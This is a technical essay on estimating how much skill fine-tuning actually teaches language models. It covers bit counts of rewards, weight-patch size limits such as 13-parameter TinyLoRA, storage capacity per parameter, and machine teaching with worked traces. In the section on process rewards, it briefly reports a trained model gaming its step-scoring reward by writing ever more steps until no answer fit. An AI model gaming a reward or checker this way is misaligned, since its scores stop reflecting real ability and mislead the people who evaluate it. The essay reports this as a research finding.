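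The only problem in this run is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail, and the recorded answer is 12.8. Before training, 6.3% of the model's attempts ended with that answer, so the answer key supplies about four bits. Wang and colleagues chose the problem from a pool of 1,209, which adds at most 10 bits. Apart from the text of the problem, almost two million episodes therefore supplied about 14 bits about the task.

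The recorded answer isn't even quite right. The cube root of 2,048 is about 12.699, and 57.8% of the starting model's attempts gave 12.7. Wang and colleagues repeated the run with other answers as the key:

| Answer that earned the reward | MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (recorded) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (more accurate) | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes guesses it) | 57.0% |
| A six-digit number the model never guesses | 64.4% |

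With the six-digit number, the model never earned a reward, but its score still rose 28 points from 36.0%. Training without any reward, described earlier, gave about the same gain in 20 steps (about 20,000 attempts). So roughly 70% of the full improvement needed neither correct answers nor much computation, and was very probably elicitation. Wang and colleagues report that some of the gain in such runs comes from fixing the answers' format.

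The remaining ten points or so are harder to classify. The content of the key matters, since the model scored much lower when the answer 4 was rewarded than it did with no rewards. But four bits can't describe any mathematics, so if the model gained new structure, that structure came from computation on its own attempts.

The timing is consistent with this. The model was solving its one problem almost every time before step 100, so the rewards carried little information after that. Yet its average score over six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. In a run on a geometry problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. When Wang and colleagues left out the term that encourages varied output, training on the sail problem brought little improvement beyond step 150.

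Training on the same problem raised the six-benchmark average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 17.8 points but that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by only 1.5. Training on all 1,209 problems raised Llama's average by only 2.3 points, so a shortage of problems doesn't explain its small gain. The gap between the two models probably comes from what they had learned beforehand.

### What the count leaves out

A strict count also has to include the prompts Bob received, which can contain more bits than the rewards. If 10,000 problems average 70 tokens each at one bit per token, they add 700,000 bits. Training doesn't usually teach the model to predict the prompts, but every attempt depends on them. For example, a prompt might explain long multiplication, and RL would then reinforce attempts that follow the explanation. The model may go on using the method when later prompts don't mention it.

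A single prompt can also take a lot of effort to design. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, an artificial problem that combined several sciences and a broad range of skills worked better for RL than any single natural problem. Its answer key might take only a few bits, but writing the problem required knowing which skills belong together, and the problem's text contains some of that knowledge.

Omitting observations is a more serious mistake for agents, models that use tools, run code or browse the web. Suppose a coding agent opens a documentation page with 2,000 tokens that it couldn't have predicted well, copies a function from it and passes the tests. The reward conveys at most one bit on average, but the update makes the copied function more likely. Alice would have to send Bob the page, which could take as many bits as 2,000 rewards or more. An evaluator should therefore add the code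 length of everything the environment returned, or at least of every distinct page and message.

The derivation by Thinking Machines doesn't cover this information. Their inequality limits what an update can reveal about the reward function, not about the rest of the world. They say the limit of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients. RL algorithms that train the model to predict its observations could learn much more from each episode. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) that designing agents that learn from little data requires a better understanding of how agents acquire information.

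Many developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations before starting RL, and those demonstrations may contain millions of bits. If the evaluator compares the final model with the base model, the demonstrations' code length also belongs in the total.

### Room for many algorithms

At one bit per episode, the run by Thinking Machines could supply 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The Python function for long multiplication took 1,352 bits, so that is enough for more than 230 functions of that length. The 24,500 bits in the invented run would hold 18. Counting bits therefore can't show that an ordinary RL run was too small to teach a procedure, though it can show this for the rewards in a run with one problem, because 14 bits is less than two characters of code.

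The rewards in a run can carry enough bits to specify an algorithm and still fail to teach it. Suppose a method consists of 50 choices with four options each, so it takes 100 bits to describe. If each correct choice raises the pass rate noticeably, the model can learn the choices one at a time, and a few thousand attempts may be enough. If attempts pass only when all 50 choices are right, a model that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts and will never learn the method. An evaluator who suspects that RL taught a procedure can look for a sequence of easier problems, or for partial versions of the method that pass more often than guessing does. Without either, the rewards probably could not have taught it.

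### Rewards that carry more

Developers can get more than one bit from an episode in several ways, the simplest of which is partial credit. A reward with ten equally common levels conveys 3.3 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a 32-bit reward could convey up to 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

Partial credit can also make learning slower. In the number-memorising experiment, a reward based on the distance from the target offered far more information than a pass or fail, because an exact distance leaves at most two possible numbers. Yet with the distance reward, the network took 7,004 episodes to learn a number between 1 and 10, compared with 19 with the pass-or-fail reward. For larger ranges, it still hadn't learned the number after 10,000 episodes. The blog post suggests that the network settled on guesses that earned partial credit.

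Process rewards, which score each step of the working, can carry several bits per attempt if the training algorithm keeps the scores separate. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, explains that adding all the rewards in an episode into one advantage limits the information to what a single number can carry, while using a separate advantage for each step raises the limit to the entropy of the rewards. Gernitis used a separate model to score each line of working without showing it the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to between 46% and 51%, then fell to zero because the model being trained learned to write more and more steps until it ran out of space for an answer.

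On-policy distillation gives a reward for every token. The student, which is the model being trained, writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher was to write it compared with the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gives it 1/16, the reward is −3 bits. A wrong final answer may get no penalty if it follows predictably from a mistake several lines earlier, because the penalty falls on that mistake instead.

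Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites figures from the Qwen team in which 17,920 hours of processor time spent on RL raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. An evaluator should treat an on-policy distillation run more like SFT on traces than like ordinary RL, because the teacher may supply thousands of bits per attempt. Unlike in SFT, however, the teacher only grades tokens that the student generates, so it can't introduce anything the student would never generate. To teach a model the contents of internal company documents, Thinking Machines Lab trained it on the documents first.

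Written feedback has no such restriction. A critique such as "you forgot to carry the tens" takes perhaps ten bits or more and can name a step the model has never taken. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), training with written critiques converged in less than half as many steps. The paper attributes this to the extra information in the critiques, but it assumes how much there is instead of measuring it. Critiques are text from outside the model, so the evaluator can count their bits by adding up their code lengths, as for demonstrations.

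More bits don't reliably produce more skill. In Gernitis's experiment, the model trained with one reward per attempt reached 52%, while the one rewarded on every token reached only 43%. The per-token reward measured resemblance to the teacher, and the single reward measured whether the answer was right.

### Why so few bits can be enough

RL can greatly improve a language model at a task within tens or hundreds of steps. The same number of pre-training steps would hardly change the model, even though they supply thousands of times more bits per token. This is probably because all the bits in the rewards are about success at the task, while most of the bits in a text are about something else.

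Suppose a trace contains 2,500 bits, of which only five affect whether the answer is right. SFT trains the model on all 2,500, and the changes that improve its wording can outweigh the few that improve its mathematics. A reward at a 50% pass rate conveys one bit, which is whether the attempt worked. An update still changes the probability of every token in the attempt, including irrelevant ones. Over many attempts, an irrelevant phrase appears about as often in passes as in fails, so its changes mostly cancel out, while the changes to a useful step add up because it appears more often in passes.

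"Success at the task" here means whatever the checker rewards. If a model loses marks for not putting its answer in a box, some of the bits will teach it to use the box.

Policy gradients usually work better than SFT on the model's own successful attempts, even though SFT computes a loss on every token. This is mostly unsurprising once the bits are counted properly. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that filtering a model's attempts reduces the information back to a constant number of bits per attempt. Bob can generate the successful attempts himself, so Alice only has to tell him which ones passed. The text of those attempts may have a code length of thousands of bits, but none of it is new to Bob. SFT on the successes also ignores the failures, which policy gradients use.

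A few relevant bits can be enough only if the model has little left to learn about the task. Older RL systems that learned video games from nothing had to learn everything from their rewards, which took an enormous amount of play. A language model that already knows the relevant facts and methods may only need to learn which of its habits work. So, as with demonstrations, a large gain from a short run with a small total number of bits suggests elicitation, but a large total doesn't show whether the run elicited the skill or taught it.

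Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated how small the change can be. They used RL to raise Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually began its responses with "Alright", so they forced the base model to begin with the same word. This raised its score to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from RL. Choosing one word from the model's vocabulary takes at most about 17 bits, so that many bits are enough to describe this part of the gain.

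Zhang and colleagues then let the untrained model write almost everything, but used the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the untrained model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The rest of the change may still take a long description, because a typical response had about 6,200 tokens, and the trained model supplied around 250 of them based on the context. Replacing these with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't give the same benefit. Using the untrained model's most likely token at the points where the models differed gave 14.7%, only slightly better than the opening word alone.

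Repeated attempts by the untrained model are better evidence about the rest. The untrained model solved 30% of the problems at least once in 16 tries, well above the 19.3% that the trained model solved on an average try. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from doing more reliably what the model could already do occasionally.

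## Use the size of the weight change as a limit

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the trained model is the old model plus a patch, the list of changes. If Bob has the old model, Alice can send him the patch instead of the training data. If the patch takes P bits and the code for applying it takes c bits, the description length of the skill given the model is at most P + c. This holds whether the run used ten examples or a billion episodes. An evaluator who knows both P and B, the number of bits in the training data, can base the limit on the smaller one.

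The patch limit also avoids the problem that self-play posed for the budget argument. A few bits from outside and a lot of computation can build new structure in a network, but that structure has to be stored in the weights, so it counts towards P. AlphaZero's trained network, for example, would take hundreds of millions of bits to send. If a patch of a few hundred bits is enough, the old model was also only a little computation away from the skill, because Bob can apply the patch almost instantly.

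The limit is useless for ordinary fine-tuning. Training all 7.6 billion parameters of a model at 16 bits each gives a weight change of about 122 billion bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, with 3 million parameters, takes 48 million bits. To get a useful limit, an evaluator has to repeat the training with far fewer trainable parameters and see how much of the gain remains.

### A patch of 13 numbers

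Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method for this called TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix W, it works as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of W, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Keep the r strongest patterns, described by the matrices U, Σ and V. The main experiments use r = 2.
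2. Draw u random matrices P₁ to Pᵤ, each with r rows and r columns, and freeze them.
3. Train only u numbers, v₁ to vᵤ, and replace W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each trained number controls one random way of recombining the strongest patterns in W, and setting all the numbers to zero restores the original model. Different matrices can share the same numbers. Llama-3 70B has 80 layers with seven such matrices in each, so one number per matrix would require 560 numbers. If all the matrices share one number, that number can change the whole model.

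Bob can compute U, Σ and V from the weights he already has and regenerate the random matrices from an agreed seed, so Alice only has to send the trained numbers. Thirteen of them at 16 bits each take 208 bits, or 26 bytes, which is the length of the sentence "Think it through in steps."

Morris and colleagues used RL to train 13 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%, and training just one added about four points. The run made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, or 90,000 episodes. Counting one bit per reward, training supplied at most 90,000 bits, but the 13 trained numbers hold only 16 bits each, which lowers the limit to 208 bits.

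The Python function for long multiplication took 1,352 bits, so a 208-bit patch is too small to hold it, or to hold the English, arithmetic and planning that these problems need. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that only its style had to change, for example to give longer answers. But they tested only mathematics, and a patch this small may not work as well on other subjects.

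It also worked less well on Llama models, which needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get within 5% of what full fine-tuning achieved. The problems were the same in each case, so the differences probably reflect how close each model already was to having the skill, though a model's architecture may also affect how much a few shared numbers can do.

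### The model may already have scored 91%

In another table in the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 numbers, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15.

Even 88.2% is probably the wrong starting score. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores in that table from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which lists the same figures on all six benchmarks for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction-tuned model does better according to its developer, whose *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists scores of 91.6% on GSM8K and 75.5% on MATH, the larger set from which MATH500 comes. With the 13-number patch, the instruction-tuned model scored 91.8% on GSM8K and 74.6% on MATH500, about the same as its developer reported without the patch.

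The same weights can score 76% in one test and 91.6% in another because of the wording of the prompt, the length limit, or how the checker finds the answer. RL with an exact-match reward trains a model to put its answer where the checker looks. Format and prompting could therefore account for the entire 15-point gain. The 95% with 120 numbers is about three points above the developer's figure, so it may include some real improvement.

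The 3-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. In the table by Morris and colleagues, full fine-tuning raises Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 76.0% to 87.0% on GSM8K and from 55.0% to 69.0% on MATH500. For the model as released, the developer reports 86.7% on GSM8K and 65.9% on MATH.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for language models and found that, in most of them, the scores reported for the untrained models were well below Qwen's official ones. One of the seven describes the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, so part of the rise from 36.0% on MATH500 may reflect an understated starting score.

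The patch limit still holds. The model was within 208 bits of scoring 91%, and closer than that if a better prompt would have been enough. But it is unclear how much the patch added. To find out, an evaluator should first test the untrained model with several reasonable prompts and a checker that accepts correct answers in any format.

### Harder problems

Morris and colleagues also trained on 8,523 harder problems and averaged the results over six benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. The patch sizes below assume 16 bits per number.

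| Model, as labelled in the paper | Untrained | Small patch | Larger patch | All parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% (256 bits) | 46.1% (8,064 bits) | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% (208 bits) | 54.4% (6,272 bits) | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% | 43.7% (3,136 bits) | 52.8% (6,272 bits) | 59.5% |

Taken at face value, the results show that training 13 numbers gave the 7-billion-parameter model about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, its score rose from 3.3% to 16.0%, compared with 20.0% for full fine-tuning. But the row is labeled as the instruction-tuned model, while its untrained scores are the base model's. If the label is right, the row can't show how much training added. If the experiment actually started from the base model, the comparison is sound.

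The mathematics model doesn't have this problem, because Zeng and colleagues list the same scores under the same name. For that model, 392 numbers recovered 70% of the gain, which is good evidence that most of the improvement fits in 6,272 bits. Some of the improvement may again come from learning the format, since the untrained model's GSM8K score of 65.5% is low for a mathematics model.

A patch limited to 6,272 bits could hold four functions the length of the multiplication function. So the size of the larger patches rules out training having taught the model mathematics in general, but it doesn't rule out a short new procedure. At 16 bits per number, a patch would need 85 numbers to hold the multiplication function.

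### Finding the patch by trial

Training doesn't need gradients when there are so few numbers to set. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) used Bayesian optimisation to search for good TinyLoRA patches. The program tries a patch, scores it by the fraction of training problems the patched model solves, fits a statistical model to all the scores so far, and uses that model to choose the next patch. The paper compared this method with RL on ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, in 2,098 training runs.

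With one to four trained numbers, the search matched or exceeded the gains from RL while using about 30% of the computation. The search was also run with the model always choosing its most likely next token in both training and testing, which RL can't optimise directly because it needs varied attempts. In this setting, the search passed RL's final accuracy after an average of about 2,000 attempts across the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while RL used 101,000.

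This helps with the earlier worry that a long RL run might build new structure through computation. A search over four numbers with a few thousand attempts has little chance to build new structure. For the models and tasks where the search matches RL on an equally small patch, the gain was almost certainly easy to reach before training. The search can't settle what happens when RL trains billions of parameters and gains more than any small patch does.

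Trying patches at random could give an even tighter limit. Suppose one random patch in 50 reaches the target score. Alice and Bob could generate the same numbered list of random patches, and she would only have to send him the number of a good one, which takes about six bits. The patch would still take 208 bits to write out, but nearly all of those bits would be arbitrary. Kulkarni and colleagues chose each patch partly from the scores of earlier ones, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to their search. An evaluator could, however, score a few hundred random patches and count how many work.

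### Why SFT needed a larger patch

Training the same 13 numbers with SFT raised the GSM8K score much less, from 76% to 83%, and training 120 numbers added only one more point. Morris and colleagues report that SFT needs a patch 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

They explain the gap in terms of signal and noise. RL rewards depend only on success, so the effects of irrelevant wording mostly cancel. SFT trains the model to reproduce that wording too, which takes up much of the patch.

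A lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT run could have ended at the same 13 values that gave the RL run 91%. It ended elsewhere because SFT minimises the loss on the demonstrations, and other values predicted their text better. The size of the weight change that SFT needs therefore partly measures how hard the demonstrations are to imitate, and it can greatly exceed the description length of the skill.

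The style of the demonstrations may also matter. Morris and colleagues trained on the dataset's answers and note that SFT on the model's own outputs might give different results. Training on the model's own correct solutions would be a fairer comparison, because neither method would then have to change how the model writes.

Tan and colleagues tested the underlying idea by measuring how much SFT and RL store about particular training examples. They trained the same LoRA adapter with each method on three-digit addition, using 2,000 problems and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94% or 95%. They then compared how well each adapter predicted its training answers and new ones, correcting for any difference in difficulty. SFT had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and RL about 57.

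In another task they planted secret codes that the model could learn only from the training answers. SFT stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of those in eight-digit codes. RL stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so received almost no reward. This fits the signal-and-noise account. It also shows a drawback of RL, since some skills require the model to learn arbitrary details.

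### Training randomly chosen parameters

Another way to make a small patch is to train a few of the model's existing parameters and freeze the rest. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

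A patch that changes 100 parameters at 16 bits each takes 1,600 bits, and one that changes 10,000 takes 160,000 bits. Choosing the parameters at random keeps the patch short, because Bob can generate the same choice from a seed. If Alice had picked the best ones from a model with 7.6 billion parameters, identifying each one could take up to 33 bits, about twice as many as its new value.

The paper reports that its logistic curve holds across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, including reasoning models. One common form of such a curve is

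share of the gap recovered = 1 / (1 + (n₅₀/n)^k)

where n is the number of trained parameters, n₅₀ is the number that recovers half the gap, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%, which makes k about 0.64. Ten parameters would then recover 19%, while 99% would take about 130,000 parameters, or 2.1 million bits. The last four points would take about 12 times as many bits as everything before them.

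An evaluator should therefore say which score a patch limit refers to. A patch of 1,600 bits may show that a model was very close to achieving half of the improvement, even if the limit for the full improvement is too loose to show anything. The last few points of the score may depend on something the model lacked, or they may be hard to reach by changing random parameters. The paper treats its counts as upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, since a better choice of parameters or better training could lower them.

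### When an adapter runs out of room

If a small weight change does worse than a large one, it may have run out of capacity. Thinking Machines studied this by fine-tuning Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two large sets of demonstrations, Tulu3 for instruction following and part of OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. They used LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, searched for the best learning rate for each rank, and made one pass over the data.

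The loss fell along nearly the same curve for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve for a while, then kept learning but more slowly. This generally happened sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines attribute the slowdown to the adapters running out of capacity. *Bits That Count* also reports that limits on how much a model can compress into its trainable parameters predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

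A rough calculation shows when this might happen. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters and, at about two bits per parameter, could store 6 million bits. That is enough to memorise every token of the 1,000 traces from *s1*, an estimated 2.4 million bits, but not the full pool of 59,000 traces, which is about 106 million bits. However, a model doesn't need to memorise its training data to improve on new examples, and Thinking Machines say it is an open question how much capacity supervised learning needs.

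LoRA can also fall behind for reasons unrelated to capacity. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, it did worse than full fine-tuning when the batches were large, and raising the rank didn't help. Adapters on only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, did worse than adapters of the same size on the MLP layers, which process each position separately. If an evaluator raises the rank and the gap to full fine-tuning stays the same, capacity probably isn't the cause.

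The size needed also depends on the demonstrations. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) fine-tuned two Gemma-3 models on GSM8K with 20 to 30 sizes of LoRA adapter each, and found that the smallest sufficient size changed with how the working was written out, even though the problems were the same. So the size of the smallest adapter that works for one set of demonstrations is only an upper bound on what the skill requires.

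### How many bits a parameter holds

A 16-bit parameter takes 16 bits to send, but training stores much less information in it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented facts with a known amount of information, written in the same form as "the capital of the USA is Washington D.C." They report that the models stored two bits per parameter, even when each parameter had only 8 bits of precision.

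*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random data and estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family. For example, a sequence of 64 tokens drawn evenly from 2,048 possibilities contains 704 bits, so a trained model that can encode it in 300 bits must have stored 404 bits about it.

Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a small model, slightly above the 2 to 3.4 bits for LoRA adapters. An adapter's placement mattered almost as much as its size. At nearly the same size, an adapter on the MLP layers stored about 50% more than one on the attention layers. Stopping training early lowered the figures by 14% to 34%.

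Other set-ups give quite different numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter when its models memorised random labels. Tan and colleagues found 0.19 bits per parameter for prompt tuning, which trains a set of artificial input tokens instead of the model's weights.

For a strict limit, the evaluator should use the full 16 bits per parameter, because the measured capacities show only what ordinary training stored, and a better method might store more. The measured capacities are useful for rough estimates with adapters of similar size and kind. They may not apply to just 13 parameters, for which they would give 26 to 52 bits, because the smallest LoRA adapter that Tan and colleagues measured had about 12,000.

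### What to add to the patch

Choosing the best of N runs can add up to log₂ N bits, which is 10 bits for 1,000 runs and 20 for a million. It adds bits only if Bob needs to know what was chosen. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each patch size and reported the best. This adds nothing to the patch, because Bob receives the final numbers and doesn't need to know how Alice found them. If Alice had also tried 1,000 seeds for the frozen random matrices, she would have to tell him which one she used, which would take up to 10 bits. When the evaluator counts the training data instead of the patch, Bob has to repeat the winning run, so any choice of settings or seed also adds bits.

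These additions are small compared with most patches, but 10 more bits would increase the total for a patch with one 16-bit number by over 60%. Choosing the best of many runs can also inflate the score, especially on a test with 30 problems, so the evaluator should test the chosen model again on new problems.

The total should also include anything else the trained model needs at test time. If the model reaches its score only with a particular prompt, the evaluator should add the prompt's code length. The total also depends on the starting model. A 208-bit patch to an instruction-tuned model shows how close that model was to the skill, but the base model may have been much further away, because instruction tuning changed billions of parameters.

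### When the patch is large

A large patch doesn't show that training added much. In the addition experiment by Tan and colleagues, the adapter had 2.2 million parameters and took about 35 million bits to send. It could probably have stored over 4 million bits, but SFT stored in it only about 193 bits specific to the training examples, plus whatever it learned about addition in general. Full fine-tuning is a more extreme case. In the harder-problem experiments, training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 91.7% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 91.8% from training 13 numbers.

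An evaluator with a large patch can try to shrink it by retraining with fewer parameters or rounding the trained values, then check whether the score holds. Low precision can hinder training. With patches smaller than a kilobyte, Morris and colleagues got better results from 32-bit numbers than from twice as many 16-bit ones, so it may work better to train at 32 bits and round afterwards.

If every small patch fails, the model may have lacked the skill. It is also possible that the frozen random matrices don't allow the change the skill needs, or that training missed values that would have worked, as SFT did with the same 13 numbers that RL trained successfully. An evaluator should try both RL and SFT, and more than one way of building the patch, before treating the failure as evidence that fine-tuning taught the skill.

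## Test whether a few dense demonstrations could teach an algorithm

A trace that shows every step of a procedure can contain the whole procedure, so a handful of such traces could teach a model an algorithm it had never seen. The budget argument doesn't rule this out, since even the 20 reasoning traces that Du and colleagues used had room for a short new procedure. Whether traces do teach procedures depends on how much of the procedure they contain and how much of that content gradient descent extracts.

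### An invented rule

Suppose someone invents a rule that turns any number into a single digit, using a secret table:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes | 7 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The running digit starts at 0. For each digit of the number, from left to right, add it to the running digit, keep only the last digit of the sum, and look that up in the table to get the new running digit. The answer is the running digit at the end. For 582, the steps are:

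1. 0 + 5 = 5, and 5 becomes 2.
2. 2 + 8 = 10, so keep 0, and 0 becomes 7.
3. 7 + 2 = 9, and 9 becomes 4.

The bare answer is 4, while a trace includes all three lines.

The table uses each digit once, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible tables, and it takes about 21.8 bits to identify one. The rest of the rule fits in a short Python function, where T is the table and n is the list of digits:

```
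def f(n):
 r=0
 for d in n:r=T[(r+d)%10]
 return r
```

These 50 characters take 400 bits, or perhaps 100 when encoded with the predictions of a model that knows Python well. So the rule takes about 22 bits for a learner that lacks only the table, and about 120 bits for one that knows Python but not the rule's form.

A bare answer is one of ten digits, so it supplies at most 3.3 bits on average. Six answers have only a million possible combinations, so no set of six questions can distinguish all the tables. If the questions are random 20-digit numbers, a wrong table gives the right answer about one time in ten, and eight answers will usually leave only the correct table. A learner that also had to find the form of the rule would need about 40 answers and might have to search through about 10³⁶ candidate programs.

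The trace for a 20-digit number has 20 lines. If each line has 20 tokens and the model's loss averages half a bit per token, the trace takes 200 bits to encode, about 60 times as many as one answer. Most of those bits concern layout and wording, and at most 22 concern the table, but a single trace often contains all 22. The learner needs to see only nine of the table's ten entries, because the tenth follows by elimination. One trace for a random 20-digit number includes at least nine entries about 65% of the time, and two traces together do so more than 99% of the time.

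So two traces can supply the information that would otherwise take about eight answers, or about 40 if the form of the rule is also unknown. They also write out the steps, so the model doesn't need to search. If someone drew the table at random after pre-training, a model that mastered the rule from two traces must have learned the table from them.

### The smallest set of examples that teaches a concept

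Machine teaching is the study of the smallest example set from which a learner can identify a concept. Its best-known measure, the teaching dimension, is the smallest number of examples that rules out every concept except the right one. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns developed it in the 1990s. For the invented rule, the teaching dimension is at most nine with bare answers, because nine one-digit questions give nine table entries directly.

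With traces, the teaching dimension is one, because a teacher who knows the table can choose the number 194,494,974, whose trace looks up 1 through 9 in order. The first line is 0 + 1 = 1, and 1 becomes 3. The second line is 3 + 9 = 12, whose last digit is 2, and 2 becomes 9.

A single bare answer can also be enough if the learner knows how the teacher chose the number. The second digit is 9, and adding it to the running digit must give a sum ending in 2, so the running digit was 3 and 1 becomes 3. The learner can work out eight entries this way, and the answer, 4, determines the other two. The nine digits of the question can hold about 30 bits, which is more than the table needs. An evaluator who counted only the answer would find 3.3 bits and wrongly conclude that the example couldn't have taught the rule.

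In 2019, Telle and colleagues proposed measuring teaching size, the number of bits in the examples. Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues (2021), in *Think Big, Teach Small*, explain that a concept can have a small teaching dimension, meaning it takes few examples to teach, even if those examples are enormous. In the teaching-size framework, the learner picks the shortest program that fits the examples, so the teacher only has to rule out programs shorter than the target. The examples are often shorter than the target program itself. For instance, a few odd numbers can teach what an odd number is in less space than a definition.

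This is consistent with the budget argument. The learner already has a list of all possible programs ordered by length, and the examples only have to single out one of them. The teaching size therefore depends on the learner, just as the description length of a skill depends on the model.

### Teaching language models with minimal examples

Jaimovitch-López and colleagues tested whether language models could learn from such minimal sets. They generated short programs in a language with seven instructions. Each program turns one string of 0s and 1s into another. For each program, they found the smallest set of examples that would teach it to the ideal learner. The inputs and outputs in each set totalled at most 7 bits. There are 17,252 possible sets of this size, so picking one takes about 14 bits. The 7-bit figure doesn't count the information about where each string begins and ends.

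A one-instruction program prints the first character of the input, and the example "0 gives 0" is enough to teach it. A four-instruction program prints 011 if the input starts with 0, 1 if it starts with 1, and 00 if it is empty. It also needs only one example, "0 gives 011".

The experiment put the examples in the prompts of GPT-2 and several versions of GPT-3, without any fine-tuning. Thirty people and two systems that search for programs received the same examples. Each learner predicted the outputs for five new inputs after seeing the minimal set, again after two more examples, and again after another three. On eight programs, the largest GPT-3 model had the highest average accuracy at every stage, ahead of the people. Its results on a larger sample of 300 programs were lower:

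| Length of program | Minimal set | Two more examples | Five more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 instructions | 37% | 47% | 75% |
| 3–4 instructions | 20% | 39% | 47% |
| 5–6 instructions | 7% | 19% | 30% |
| 7–8 instructions | 10% | 19% | 22% |

The minimal sets contained enough information for a learner that selects the shortest program in that language. GPT-3 had different inductive biases, so it needed more examples, and even eight were often too few. It also did worse on programs with loops. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages are out of date, but the problem would remain for any model whose biases differ from the ones the teacher assumed. The examples contained only answers, so the study doesn't show what traces would have added.

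### Theory on traces and answers

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up the framework that most later theory uses. A fixed rule maps the text so far to the next token. The same rule applies at every step, just as the invented rule uses the same table for every digit. After T steps, the last token is the answer. The learner sees either the whole trace or only the answer, and has to predict the answers to new questions.

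Joshi and colleagues showed that the number of traces needed grows at most logarithmically with T, and that the number of answers needed grows at most linearly, which it does for some families of rules. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) then proved that the number of traces needn't grow with T at all. It also showed that with answers alone, almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur, depending on the family of rules.

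Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, found a fairly simple training method that needs only

n = O((d + log(1/δ)) / ε)

traces when every token is a 0 or a 1. Here ε is the acceptable error rate, δ is the acceptable chance of missing it, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how varied the family of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a rule for every possible combination of 0s and 1s as outputs. No method can do better by more than a constant factor. Since T doesn't appear in the formula, the bound on the number of traces is the same for a procedure with 1,000 steps as for one with a single step.

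The method trains several models on random resamples of the traces and chooses each token by a vote among them. For a single model that reproduces every training trace, the number of traces needed can grow with the logarithm of T. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a single model, so even in theory it may need more traces than the best method.

These results concern how the number of examples grows with T, and they don't give the value of one trace compared with one answer. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by asking how often a wrong rule would produce the same trace and answer as the right one:

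I = −ln P(same trace and same answer)

They use the rule with an error rate above ε that is hardest to tell apart from the right one. If there are N possible rules, (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / I traces are enough.

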